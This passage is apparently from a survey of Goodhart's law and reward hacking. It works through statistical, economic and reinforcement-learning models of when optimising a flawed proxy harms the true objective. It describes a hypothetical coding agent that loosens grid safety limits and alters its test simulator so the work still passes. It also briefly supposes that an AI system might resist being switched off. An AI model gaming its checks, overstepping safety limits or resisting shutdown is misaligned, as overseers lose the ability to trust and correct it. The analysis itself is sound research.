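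From this case they derive a rule of thumb that, if the correlation between U and V is ρ, it can be counterproductive to keep less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, the rule sets the limit at the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule is much too cautious when errors are normal. In the normal example above, the correlation is about 0.71, so the rule would forbid any selection, although choosing the best of 1,000 is clearly worthwhile. Even with power-law errors, the rule can be too strict. In one of their cases, where V also followed a power law, the harm began only at around the top one in four million, although the rule put the limit near one in 256.

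Evidence about the errors of actual AI systems is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores two reward models gave to random text, and the scores one of them gave to 16,000 passages from a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for one ambiguous set. They also searched for unusually high-scoring text and found none with a reward large enough to cause the catastrophic result. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, but the researchers could not search all of the more than 10^2000 possible texts. Earlier experiments had found that optimising small reward models too hard does reduce true performance. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of V.

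### When the error depends on the outcome

The equation U = V + X always holds if X is defined as U − V, but the assumption that V and X are independent is doubtful. Thomas and Kwa acknowledge in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that elaborate plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to judge, so both V and X vary more among such plans. They add that training differs from drawing candidates at random and keeping the high scorers, because the training method itself makes some solutions more likely than others.

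If the error depends on V, selection can be worse than choosing at random, even when the error averages zero at every value of V. The ten actions worth $10 or −$20 are a small example, because the bad actions had the noisiest estimates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that average V can fall without limit as selection gets stricter. In their construction, the error has the same average and variance at every value of V, but extreme errors are more common when V is lower, so strict selection favours terrible outcomes. Average V cannot fall like this when the error is independent of V, however heavy the error's tail.

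A more surprising example from Kwa and colleagues involves only normal errors. V has a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and there is no error outside that range. To score 6, an outstanding outcome must be worth 6, which has a chance of about one in a billion. A mediocre outcome worth 1 needs an error of only 5, which is far more likely, so nearly all of the highest scorers are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues say average V approaches zero as the required score rises, but the limit should be 1, because a higher V still makes an outcome in the mediocre range more likely to pass. The gains still stop, whereas they would continue forever if the error were the same at every value of V, so making the proxy more accurate for the best outcomes has made strong selection much less useful.

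In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the dependence arises because a recommendation algorithm changes its user's stated preferences, which drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the true objective had a correlation of 0.8. The highest score on the true objective was 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on it. The researchers present this as an illustration, not as strong evidence about real recommendation systems.

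Dependence between errors and outcomes can also help. Thomas and Kwa note that some very good plans may be easier to check than others, as when a plan comes with a formal proof. If the proxy is most accurate for the worst outcomes, it will rarely score a terrible outcome as good. The objection to independence therefore shows that a designer needs to know which outcomes large errors affect as well as how often they occur, but it does not show that strong optimisation usually fails.

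### Whether anyone can find the breaking point in advance

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David use this work to argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can express the true objective mathematically and so nobody can know how the tail of the error compares with the tail of V. Avoiding the strong law requires the error to have the thinner tail, which they think is unlikely for something as complicated as human preferences. They therefore argue for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI systems.

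The lesson-plan example partly supports them. Errors of 100 or more affect one plan in 10,000. If the school checked 1,000 randomly chosen plans, it would have about a 90% chance of finding no error that large, even though such errors decide which plans pass a cut-off of 100. Testing ordinary cases can therefore give false confidence.

But the school can measure understanding without a formula for it, by questioning the pupils. It would learn much more by checking the highest-scoring plans than by checking plans at random. Fewer than 1% of the plans that pass a cut-off of 11 are worthless, compared with about 45% of those that pass a cut-off of 100, so checking 20 plans at each level would probably reveal the decline. This method detects the decline only after it has begun. That hardly matters for lesson plans, but the paper's main concern is an irreversible loss of control over AI, where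 detecting the problem afterwards might be too late.

The argument also requires a breaking point, and with independent normal errors there is none. The three authors acknowledge that the proofs they rely on cover only particular families of distributions, so their view that the strong law is a plausible default is a judgement about what real errors are like. There could also be more than one turning point. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations with log-normal errors, which are heavy-tailed, V rose, fell and then rose above its first peak, although they warn that the numbers may be unreliable.

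*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the case for a limit with a different model, in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless people have used an astronomical amount of information to specify the reward. However, for any amount of information, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, a result the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". The paper proves that a useful range exists but doesn't show where it ends for a real system. Maier, Maier and David propose stopping early to leave a safety margin, which is sensible if the harm would be irreversible, but a developer would still need some estimate of where the danger begins.

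Developers can sometimes change the tail instead of estimating it. Kwa and colleagues suggest using a reward that is bounded or has light tails. This has a drawback when the true objective is itself heavy-tailed. In their example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### Proxies that err in a helpful direction

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that maximising the proxy U raises the goal V less than maximising V would, which is true almost by definition. The second is that V eventually falls as U rises, which is false for some pairs of proxy and goal.

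Armstrong shows this with a second goal, V′ = 2U − V. Wherever U and V agree, V′ agrees with them, so U looks like an equally good proxy for V and V′. But when V is below U, V′ is above U by the same amount. In the angle model with an error of 5 degrees, V is back to zero when U is 131, but V′ is 262. Anyone who expects optimising U to harm V must therefore know something about V beyond the fact that U has tracked it so far.

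Commenters on the post reply that V′ is contrived. If U is economic output and V is human flourishing, V′ is twice economic output minus human flourishing, and nobody has that goal. U works as a proxy for V′ because V′ includes U. One commenter compares the construction to moving the bullseye after seeing where the shot landed. Another argues that a past correlation between two quantities doesn't justify expecting one under conditions far outside past experience without some separate reason.

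Armstrong also gives a more natural example, which this reply does not refute. Suppose the true objective is average welfare and the proxy is the welfare of the worst-off person. The average can never be lower than the minimum, so raising the minimum far enough must raise the average too. More generally, a proxy that never scores an outcome above its true value has no upward errors for an optimiser to find.

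However, increasing such a proxy can still do harm along the way. If nine people have a welfare of 10 and one has a welfare of 1, the average is 9.1. A policy that brought everyone to 2 would double the proxy from 1 to 2 but reduce the average to 2. A proxy value of 2 guarantees only that average welfare is at least 2, which is far below the original 9.1.

### Whether a sensible agent would maximise a flawed evaluation

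Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the assumption that an agent would rate a vast number of plans and carry out the one with the highest rating. He argues that a sensible agent would avoid this procedure, knowing that it favours plans the agent has mistakenly rated too highly. As an example, Turner says that he cares about his brother and understands his brother's values imperfectly, yet does not expect that becoming much more intelligent would lead him to create a life his brother would hate. If imperfect care always led to disaster under strong optimisation, this expectation would have to be wrong.

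The statistics partly support this. In the normal example, the winner of 1,000 candidates is overrated by 2.29 on average, and the winner of three by only 0.6. Considering fewer candidates reduces this error, but in that example it reduces the winner's expected true value by the same amount. With heavy-tailed errors, a smaller search can both reduce the error and raise the winner's expected true value.

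But a short list of plans is only as safe as the process that produced it. If developers have trained a system for a long time on a flawed reward, they have already selected among a huge number of possible systems, and the few plans it considers reflect that selection. The analysis by El-Mhamdi and Hoang also applies here, since the options in their model can be a neural network's weights as well as individual plans. An agent can also run into errors without seeking a high rating. An agent that wants to make diamonds as cheaply as possible has a reason to consider how many impurities a stone can contain and still be a diamond, and this tests the weak points of its concept of a diamond.

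Turner's example is a good reason to doubt that every imperfect motive leads to disaster. It is weaker evidence about AI systems, because it rests on one person's introspection and because evolution shaped how people care for their relatives. Much depends on whether training produces an agent that treats a rating as evidence about its goal or one whose goal is the high rating itself. Only the first has a reason to discount suspiciously high scores, much as Smith and Winkler recommend.

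## Economic models: what happens to the things a proxy leaves out

A proxy can accurately measure everything it includes and still do harm by leaving something out. If the omitted thing needs the same money, time or attention as the things the proxy measures, an optimiser can raise its score by moving those resources away from the omitted thing. Economists study similar conflicts as principal–agent problems, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose incentives differ from its own.

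### Two goods and one budget

Suppose a school has 100 hours of teaching time a week. It spends 16 on mathematics, a, and 16 on music, b, and leaves the other 68 idle. Its official score depends only on mathematics, so the proxy is U = a. The true objective is

V = √a + √b

Each extra hour of either subject helps, but by less than the hour before.

To raise its score, the school first puts the idle hours into mathematics. This takes a from 16 to 84 and V from 8 to 13.2. After that, a can rise only if b falls. The next hour of mathematics adds about 0.05 to V but replaces an hour of music that contributed about 0.13, so V starts to fall at once. When no music is left, V is 10, well below its peak but still above its starting point.

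Now suppose V = ln a + ln b. The school makes the same choices, and V again rises at first, from 5.5 to 7.2. But it drops below its starting value when about 2.6 hours of music remain, and it falls without limit as b approaches zero.

| Mathematics, a (also the proxy score) | Music, b | V = √a + √b | V = ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| 84 | 16 | 13.2 | 7.2 |
| 97.4 | 2.6 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
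| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | No lower limit |

The outcome depends on how much the last hour of music is worth. Losing it subtracts one point if value is calculated with square roots, but the loss is unlimited if value is calculated with logarithms, and no number of extra hours of mathematics can make up for it.

### The general theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper first presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, prove a general version. They begin with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too. Food in this story is like music in the logarithmic model. Their own model has four parts:

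- The world has a number of features that people value, and V rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited. More of any feature costs more, and the total cost must stay within a budget. Each feature also has a lower bound.
- The proxy, U, rises with every feature it counts, but it leaves out at least one.
- An agent changes the world gradually, stays within the budget and eventually pushes U as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing else about how the agent works.

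The first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lower bound. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its lower bound. The agent could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy counts. That would raise U, so U could not have been at its highest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result may even be optimal, since it might be best to have as little as possible of the omitted features. Their second theorem therefore adds a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level of V, the set of feasible states of the world at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than the chosen level.

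If compactness holds, V eventually ends up at or below any chosen level, provided that an omitted feature's lower bound is low enough. This applies from any starting point and to any proxy that leaves something out. If compactness fails, then for at least one such proxy and path, V does not stay below some level. Compactness tends to hold when returns diminish, so that each further increase in a feature adds less value for the resources it uses.

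The logarithmic school model meets both conditions if each subject is measured by the logarithm of its hours, because the logarithm of b has no lower bound. In the square-root model, b cannot fall below zero, where the damage is still modest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a service that recommends online content. V is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the service starts with one unit each of revenue and engagement and seven units each of diversity and well-being, so V is 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement at first raises V, which peaks at 20 when there are five units of each of the four. If the shift continues, the service ends with about seven units each of revenue and engagement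 and none of the other two, and V falls to 14.1, below its starting value. The loss is limited because, under this budget, making diversity negative would use up resources instead of freeing them.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) thought its results depended heavily on the assumption that V, U and the cost all rise with every feature. The reviewer fairly summarised the second theorem as the claim that moving arbitrarily far does unlimited harm unless there is a way to move arbitrarily far without doing unlimited harm. The theorem makes the logic of the Midas story precise, but it doesn't establish how low the omitted features can go in a real case or how much that would matter.

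### Whether compactness is the right condition

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when optimising a proxy does harm.

It is too weak because V may not fall below its starting value even when compactness holds. In Neth's example, the world has two features, x and y, say happiness and beauty. V is x + y, the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20, and neither feature can go below zero. Maximizing a proxy that counts only x leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the world starts with two units of each, V rises from 4 to 4.25. If it starts with three of each, V falls from 6 to 4.25. This is the logarithmic school model with a smaller budget and a minimum of one hour of music, and that minimum prevents a disaster.

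Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any V that has a lowest possible level. Every state within the resource limit is at least as good as that level, and the set of these states is unbounded when the lower bounds on the features are ignored, as they are in the definition. But a V with a lowest level can still fall badly. If the school's true objective is a × b instead of ln a + ln b, every mix of the two subjects keeps the same rank, but V now goes from 256 up to 1,344 and then down to zero. The school still ends up with the worst possible result, but V no longer falls without limit and compactness fails.

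Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. Minimal Balance requires that whenever V is as high as possible, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. By the first theorem, fully optimising the proxy then can't produce the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is stricter, requires that some omitted feature is above its lower bound today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the current one. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than when they started.

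In the square-root model, the best division is 50 hours of each subject, which gives a V of 14.1. Minimal Balance therefore holds. Actual Balance fails from a start of 16 hours each, because V rises from 8 to 10 even though the school ends up with no music. In Neth's terms, the ideal proxy loss is 4.1, the gap between the best outcome and the one the proxy leads to. The actual proxy loss, measured from the starting point, is −2, which is a gain. If finding and pursuing the true objective lowered V by more than 4.1, the school would do better to use the proxy.

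Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it requires that losing all of the omitted feature be worse than the present. But this makes it easier to apply than compactness, because one can ask of each thing a proxy leaves out whether any gain elsewhere would make up for losing it completely. The answer depends only on how people rank outcomes, so the outcomes don't need numerical values. Neth acknowledges that the result concerns the long run and doesn't indicate how soon V would fall.

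### Proxies that count everything

A proxy can also include every valued feature but combine them wrongly, a case that Neth notes the original model does not cover. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend a similar model to this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They find a condition under which some proxies are catastrophic even though they depend on every feature.

The school example shows how much the form of the proxy matters. Suppose the score is a + 0.9b, so that music counts for almost as much as mathematics. Once the idle hours are gone, replacing an hour of music with an hour of mathematics always adds 0.1 to the score, so the school still gives up music completely and V ends at 10. But if the score is √a + 0.9√b, the school settles on about 55 hours of mathematics and 45 of music, and V is within 0.2% of its maximum. Both scores give music the same weight,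 but the second also reflects that music becomes more valuable as it becomes scarce, which matters far more here than getting the weight exactly right.

### Why the starting point matters

In the square-root model, as in the angle model, a flawed proxy does more harm to a system that already works well. The table shows this for schools that start with equal hours of each subject.

| Hours of each subject at the start | V at the start | Highest V | V when music is gone |
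|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| 36 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 10.0 |

In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth argues that most real systems start near a Pareto optimum, where no measure of performance can improve without another getting worse. Everyone tends to agree to changes that improve one measure and harm none, so organisations make them quickly.

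The value of the nails from Wentworth's factory depends on their number, size and strength. Counting nails is a safe way to decide how many machines to buy, because machines affect only the number. It is a bad way to choose a mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails by making each one smaller. At a Pareto optimum, every remaining way to make more nails makes them smaller or weaker. It need not do both, although Wentworth writes that all the other measures must suffer.

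Optimising for a proxy can raise V before lowering it. A factory with a perfectionist culture may be making too few nails, so pressure to make more would help at first. A school with 16 hours of mathematics and 84 of music has no idle time, but optimising for mathematics still raises its V from 13.2 to 14.1 before V starts to fall.

Wentworth's claim about real systems rests on reasoning about how organisations behave, without data. Where the claim is false and a system has plenty of slack, even a crude proxy can do a lot of good.

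### Changing the proxy, and a dilemma for decision theory

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to avoid the loss. The first is for the agent to keep every omitted feature constant. The school would keep its 16 hours of music, put the idle time into mathematics and stop at the peak of 13.2. But another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this can be harmful in a world that changes on its own. If the height of a growing tree were an omitted feature, the agent would have to keep cutting it back.

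The second is for people to replace the proxy regularly. They would work out which features currently add the most value for the resources they use, and make those the new proxy. At 84 hours of mathematics and 16 of music, an extra hour of music is worth 2.3 times as much as an extra hour of mathematics, so the school would switch to rewarding music. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that V then keeps improving until the most valuable features are equally worth increasing, which in the school happens at 50 hours each. The proof assumes that the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

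The reviewer and Neth both object that this requires knowing the true objective, in which case there would be little need for a proxy. Neth prefers to stop whenever things are getting worse and then look for a better proxy, which requires only a sense of whether V is rising or falling. But harm can appear late or have an unrelated cause, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

Neth extends the argument to decision theory, which recommends choosing whatever maximises a utility function. A function that captured everything people care about would be too complicated to write down, so any function simple enough to use, such as one that counts only money, would leave things out. Maximising it would eventually do harm. Neth applies this to cost-benefit analysis, to economic policy aimed only at raising gross domestic product and to the measures that effective altruists use to compare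 ways of doing good.

A defender of decision theory could reply that nobody has to write the utility function down. If a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, such as preferring A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, then theorems guarantee that some utility function describes them. Neth answers that consistency is too weak a standard, because an AI system with perfectly consistent preferences could still kill everyone.

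The dilemma is most serious for someone who has great power and pursues one fixed measure for a long time. It is much less serious for a government that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose between two bridge designs, since that choice may never come close to exhausting what the analysis leaves out. Neth accepts that proxies may be fine for people who don't optimise too hard.

### An agent that partly cares about what the proxy omits

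The school has so far ignored music completely, but real agents often care somewhat about work that nobody measures. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, include this possibility. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the true objective. If a dimension has a true weight w and the evaluation gives it a weight r, the agent acts as if its weight were

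- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)w if the evaluation omits it

Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less than the ideal effort into the omitted dimensions and that the overall result is worse than the ideal. This happens because the omitted dimensions lose a larger share of their true weight than any others. They present this as an instance of a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that agents shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones.

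The loss can be small. Suppose both subjects in the square-root model have a true weight of 1, but the evaluation gives mathematics a weight of 1 and omits music. With λ = 0.5, the school spends 80 hours on mathematics and 20 on music, and V is 13.4, while the best possible is 14.1. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99 hours on mathematics and one on music, and V is 10.9. Both results are better than the original 8, so the theorem doesn't show that optimisation leaves people worse off than before.

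Wang and Huang's proof covers only evaluations that leave some dimensions out altogether. They argue that their theorem applies to every realistic evaluation, including one that gives a single overall score, because they count such a score as covering only one dimension. But a school that maximised the single score √a + √b would divide its time perfectly.

A second result concerns AI agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a database. Each tool can go wrong by itself, and each pair can go wrong in combination. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. If developers can evaluate only five dimensions per tool, their coverage falls from 91% with 10 tools to 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage approaches zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation rises at least as fast as the square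 of that number.

Their further claim that reward hacking therefore grows without bound does not follow. Consider 100 equally important dimensions in a square-root model, with λ = 0.5 and a weight of 1 on each dimension that the evaluation covers. Covering 50 dimensions loses about 5% of the possible value, and covering only one loses about 0.5%, because a single favoured dimension can't draw much effort away from the other 99. The loss would be much larger if developers concentrated the whole reward on the few dimensions they could still evaluate. A developer who adds tools therefore needs to track both the number of remaining checks and the weight on each.

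### How much a designer would have to specify

The natural response to these results is to leave less out of the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* studies how much information a designer would have to supply to make a reward safe for an extremely capable agent. In its model, the reward depends only on outcomes, and the agent knows its environment and chooses a policy that maximises the reward.

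The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. One is the value of acting without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. The other is the value of competently pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want, which could be far worse because the robot might rearrange the world to suit that goal. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold T between the two.

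To stay above the threshold, the reward must contain at least this many bits of information about the true objective:

(1/p) × [T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))]

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The quantity q is the average value of pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and so in effect has to supply a long list of good outcomes rather than just one.

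The paper suggests that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries, far too much to specify. But with T = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the formula gives a minimum of only about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. Making q a million times smaller adds only about 10 bits per entry. The minimum becomes enormous only if good outcomes are extraordinarily rare or if each particular outcome is extremely hard to bring about.

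The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is unrealistic, since someone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can infer the same about a blackout in the next. A second theorem allows perfect inference within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. According to the paper, a designer could still have to cover millions or billions of groups. If people's values follow patterns broader than these groups, a designer could convey them with much less information.

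The paper's main example also involves an omitted feature. A coding agent manages the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of power cuts and the results of simulated safety tests. Most cuts happen because the grid shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce cuts and changes the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. Because the reward omits the margin of safety, the agent uses it up, making a disastrous blackout much more likely. A designer who foresaw this could add the margin to the reward, but according to the paper, there are too many such possibilities to list in advance.

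These results apply to an agent that fully maximises its reward. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system's parameters, so a deployed system may not be maximising anything. The paper leaves open when such a system would be safe.

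## Theory for reinforcement learning: when a misspecified reward can be optimised safely

Whether it is safe to stop training partway depends on the path the policy takes during training and where it would eventually end up. For small environments, reinforcement-learning theory describes this path precisely enough to test the microscope-and-telescope analogy.

In the microscope-and-telescope analogy, the target is the true reward, V, the aim is the policy that earns the most proxy reward, U, and magnification is optimisation pressure. The target and aim fit exactly, because an agent that fully optimises U ends at the best policy by U, and the offset is the distance from there to the best policy by V. Magnification fits more loosely, because turning up a microscope's power doesn't change where it points, but harder training moves the policy, which can pass close to the target on its way to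 somewhere worse. The policy's route also bends whenever it meets a limit on what the agent can do, while a telescope's line of sight is straight.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Suppose a robot chooses at each step between cleaning and resting. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards, multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, an endless series of steps has a total weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. A robot that cleans 70% of the time gives 7 units of this weight to cleaning and 3 to resting. These two numbers are the policy's occupancy measure, which records the discounted number of times the agent takes each action, a, in each state, s:

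η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t)

If cleaning earns 3 points and resting earns 1, the policy's expected total reward is 7 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 24. The same kind of sum gives the total for any policy in any environment, so the total is linear in the occupancy measure, even when it depends on the action probabilities in a complicated way.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) treats each policy as a point. If there are finitely many states and actions, the points form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Each corner is a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Finding the best policy then becomes a linear programming problem, which means maximising a linear function within linear limits. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also explains this.

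Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. Before comparing two directions, Karwowski and colleagues remove any part of a reward that adds the same amount to every policy's score, such as an extra five points for every action. The angle between the resulting directions measures how much the rewards differ. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

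### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for proxies that would be safe under any method of optimisation. They call a proxy U and a true reward V hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise U while lowering V. If no such pair of policies exists, U and V are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. But a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. The robot loses true reward only by cleaning fewer rooms, which never raises this proxy.

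Ignoring differences in importance can be safe too. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives one point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, which is worth more than both combined.

These cases are safe only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. If it can also choose at random, a proxy that omits the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning only the kitchen earns one true point and no proxy points. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns an average of half a point on both rewards. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward U and lowers the true reward V.

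Skalse and colleagues prove a theorem about this problem that holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Among all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof is simplest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow from then on. Suppose U and V are unhackable and neither is constant. Then one policy must be best by both measures and another worst by both, because otherwise there would be a bad trade. Tossing a fair coin between these two gives a policy halfway from worst to best on both measures. Now suppose another policy is 60% of the way from worst to best on V but only 40% on U. Switching to the coin toss raises U to 50% and lowers V to 50%, which is a bad trade.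 A suitably weighted coin does the same for any other mismatch. Every policy must therefore be equally far from worst to best on both measures, so U and V rank all policies identically.

Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and to policies that are almost deterministic. The theorem still holds because any set of policies with some volume has room for a small step that raises U and lowers V whenever the two differ in direction. If they differ by one degree, a step at 89.5 degrees to U and 90.5 degrees to V raises U slightly and lowers V slightly.

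But it would be odd for training to take such a step. If both rewards have a strength of one, a sideways step of length one raises U by only 0.009 and lowers V by 0.009. A step of the same length straight along U would raise U by 1 and V by almost 1.

### Why finite sets of policies escape

A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, so a small change in the reward's direction may not reverse the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite set, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. One way to find such a proxy is to turn the reward's direction gradually until two policies are about to change places. At that point the turned reward ranks those two policies equally, but it has not put any pair in the wrong order.

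*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem the condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. The robot that only cleans or rests shows why, because all its policies lie on a line. A reward function must therefore rank them by how much they clean, rank them in the opposite order or treat them all as equal, with no safe proxy in between. The paper also considers agents that have the correct reward but plan with an inaccurate model of the world. Planning with such a model can put policies in the wrong order too, and the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward for a finite set of policies do not guarantee a safe world model.

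In the summary *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse doubts that the result for finite sets will help much in practice. The result holds because a proxy can be almost identical to the true reward, but designers usually want a much simpler one. Language models also sample their words probabilistically, so their possible policies do not form a finite set.

### A bad trade that training never makes

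A proxy is hackable if a bad trade exists, even if training never finds it, so Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would rank solving climate change below clean dishes. Skalse and colleagues are more concerned about simple behaviour with a high V and a low U, which an agent might learn early, giving people confidence in the proxy, and then abandon as training continues.

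They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". A small example shows that this does not follow. Suppose the possible policies form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). The true reward is the height, y, so the best policy is at (0, 1). The proxy points to the right of straight up, at an angle φ:

U = x sin φ + y cos φ

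Training starts the policy at (0, 0) and always moves it in the direction that raises U fastest. The policy first moves in a straight line in the proxy's direction and reaches the sloping side of the triangle after a distance of 2/(sin φ + 2 cos φ). When φ is 60 degrees, the distance is 1.07 and the policy reaches the side at (0.93, 0.54).

The policy cannot go any farther in that direction, so it moves along the side in whichever direction raises U. Each unit of movement down the side changes U by (2 sin φ − cos φ)/√5, which is a gain of 0.55 at 60 degrees. The policy therefore moves down to (2, 0), which raises U from 1.07 to 1.73 and lowers V from 0.54 to zero.

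At 20 degrees, the policy meets the side at (0.31, 0.85). Moving down the slope would now lower U by 0.11 per unit, so the policy moves up instead and ends at (0, 1), the true optimum. The direction switches at 26.6 degrees, where 2 sin φ equals cos φ.

| Angle between U and V | V on reaching the sloping side | V at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.92 | 1 |
| 20° | 0.85 | 1 |
| 26° | 0.80 | 1 |
| 27° | 0.80 | 0 |
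| 40° | 0.70 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.54 | 0 |

A telescope's miss grows gradually as its pointing error increases. In the triangle, an error of up to 26.6 degrees does not harm the final result, but a slightly larger one leads to the worst possible V. V also falls furthest from its peak when the error is just above 26.6 degrees. The fall is smaller at 60 degrees only because the peak is lower.

The proxy is hackable at every angle in the table. At 20 degrees, for example, switching from (0, 0.1) to (2, 0) would raise U from 0.09 to 0.68 and lower V from 0.1 to zero. Training that starts from (0, 0) never makes that switch. If the agent could use only the three corner policies, the proxy would be unhackable at 20 degrees but hackable at 60, which matches what happens in training.

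Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), optimisation is reward hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. The route from (0, 0) at 60 degrees is not reward hacking, because V ends where it started, although the agent has lost everything it gained. It would be reward hacking if training started at the triangle's centre of gravity, because V would rise from 0.33 to 0.51 and then fall to zero.

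### Where the climb turns harmful

Karwowski and colleagues use the same geometry to explain overshoot in polytopes of any dimension. Away from the boundary, a step in the direction of U raises V as long as the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, so harm can begin only at a boundary. Unlike the earlier angle model, which had no boundaries, this resembles the example of the school rewarded only for mathematics, which did no harm until it had no idle hours left.

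A policy in a larger polytope may meet many boundaries. Each one turns it in a new direction, which may raise or lower V. According to the paper's companion blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, V can fall only if the angle between U and V is larger than the angle between U and the boundary's normal, the direction that points straight out through the boundary.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the triangle at 20 degrees, the angle between U and the normal is only 6.6 degrees, yet V keeps rising. For a policy sliding along a single flat boundary, the exact condition is that V falls if

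cos θ < cos α cos β

where θ is the angle between U and V, α is the angle between U and the normal, and β is the angle between V and the normal. At 60 degrees, the left side is 0.50 and the right side is 0.75, so V falls. At 20 degrees, the two sides are 0.94 and 0.89, so V rises. In two dimensions, this means that V falls when U and V point to opposite sides of the normal.

Karwowski and colleagues also prove that, along the steepest route, U never rises faster after a turn than before it. In the triangle, U gains one unit per unit of distance until the policy reaches the side, then 0.55 at 60 degrees or 0.11 at 20 degrees. The slowdown is greater in the harmless 20-degree case, so the slowdown alone is not enough to tell whether V is falling. But combined with a limit on the angle, it gives an early-stopping rule.

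### How often the true reward fell

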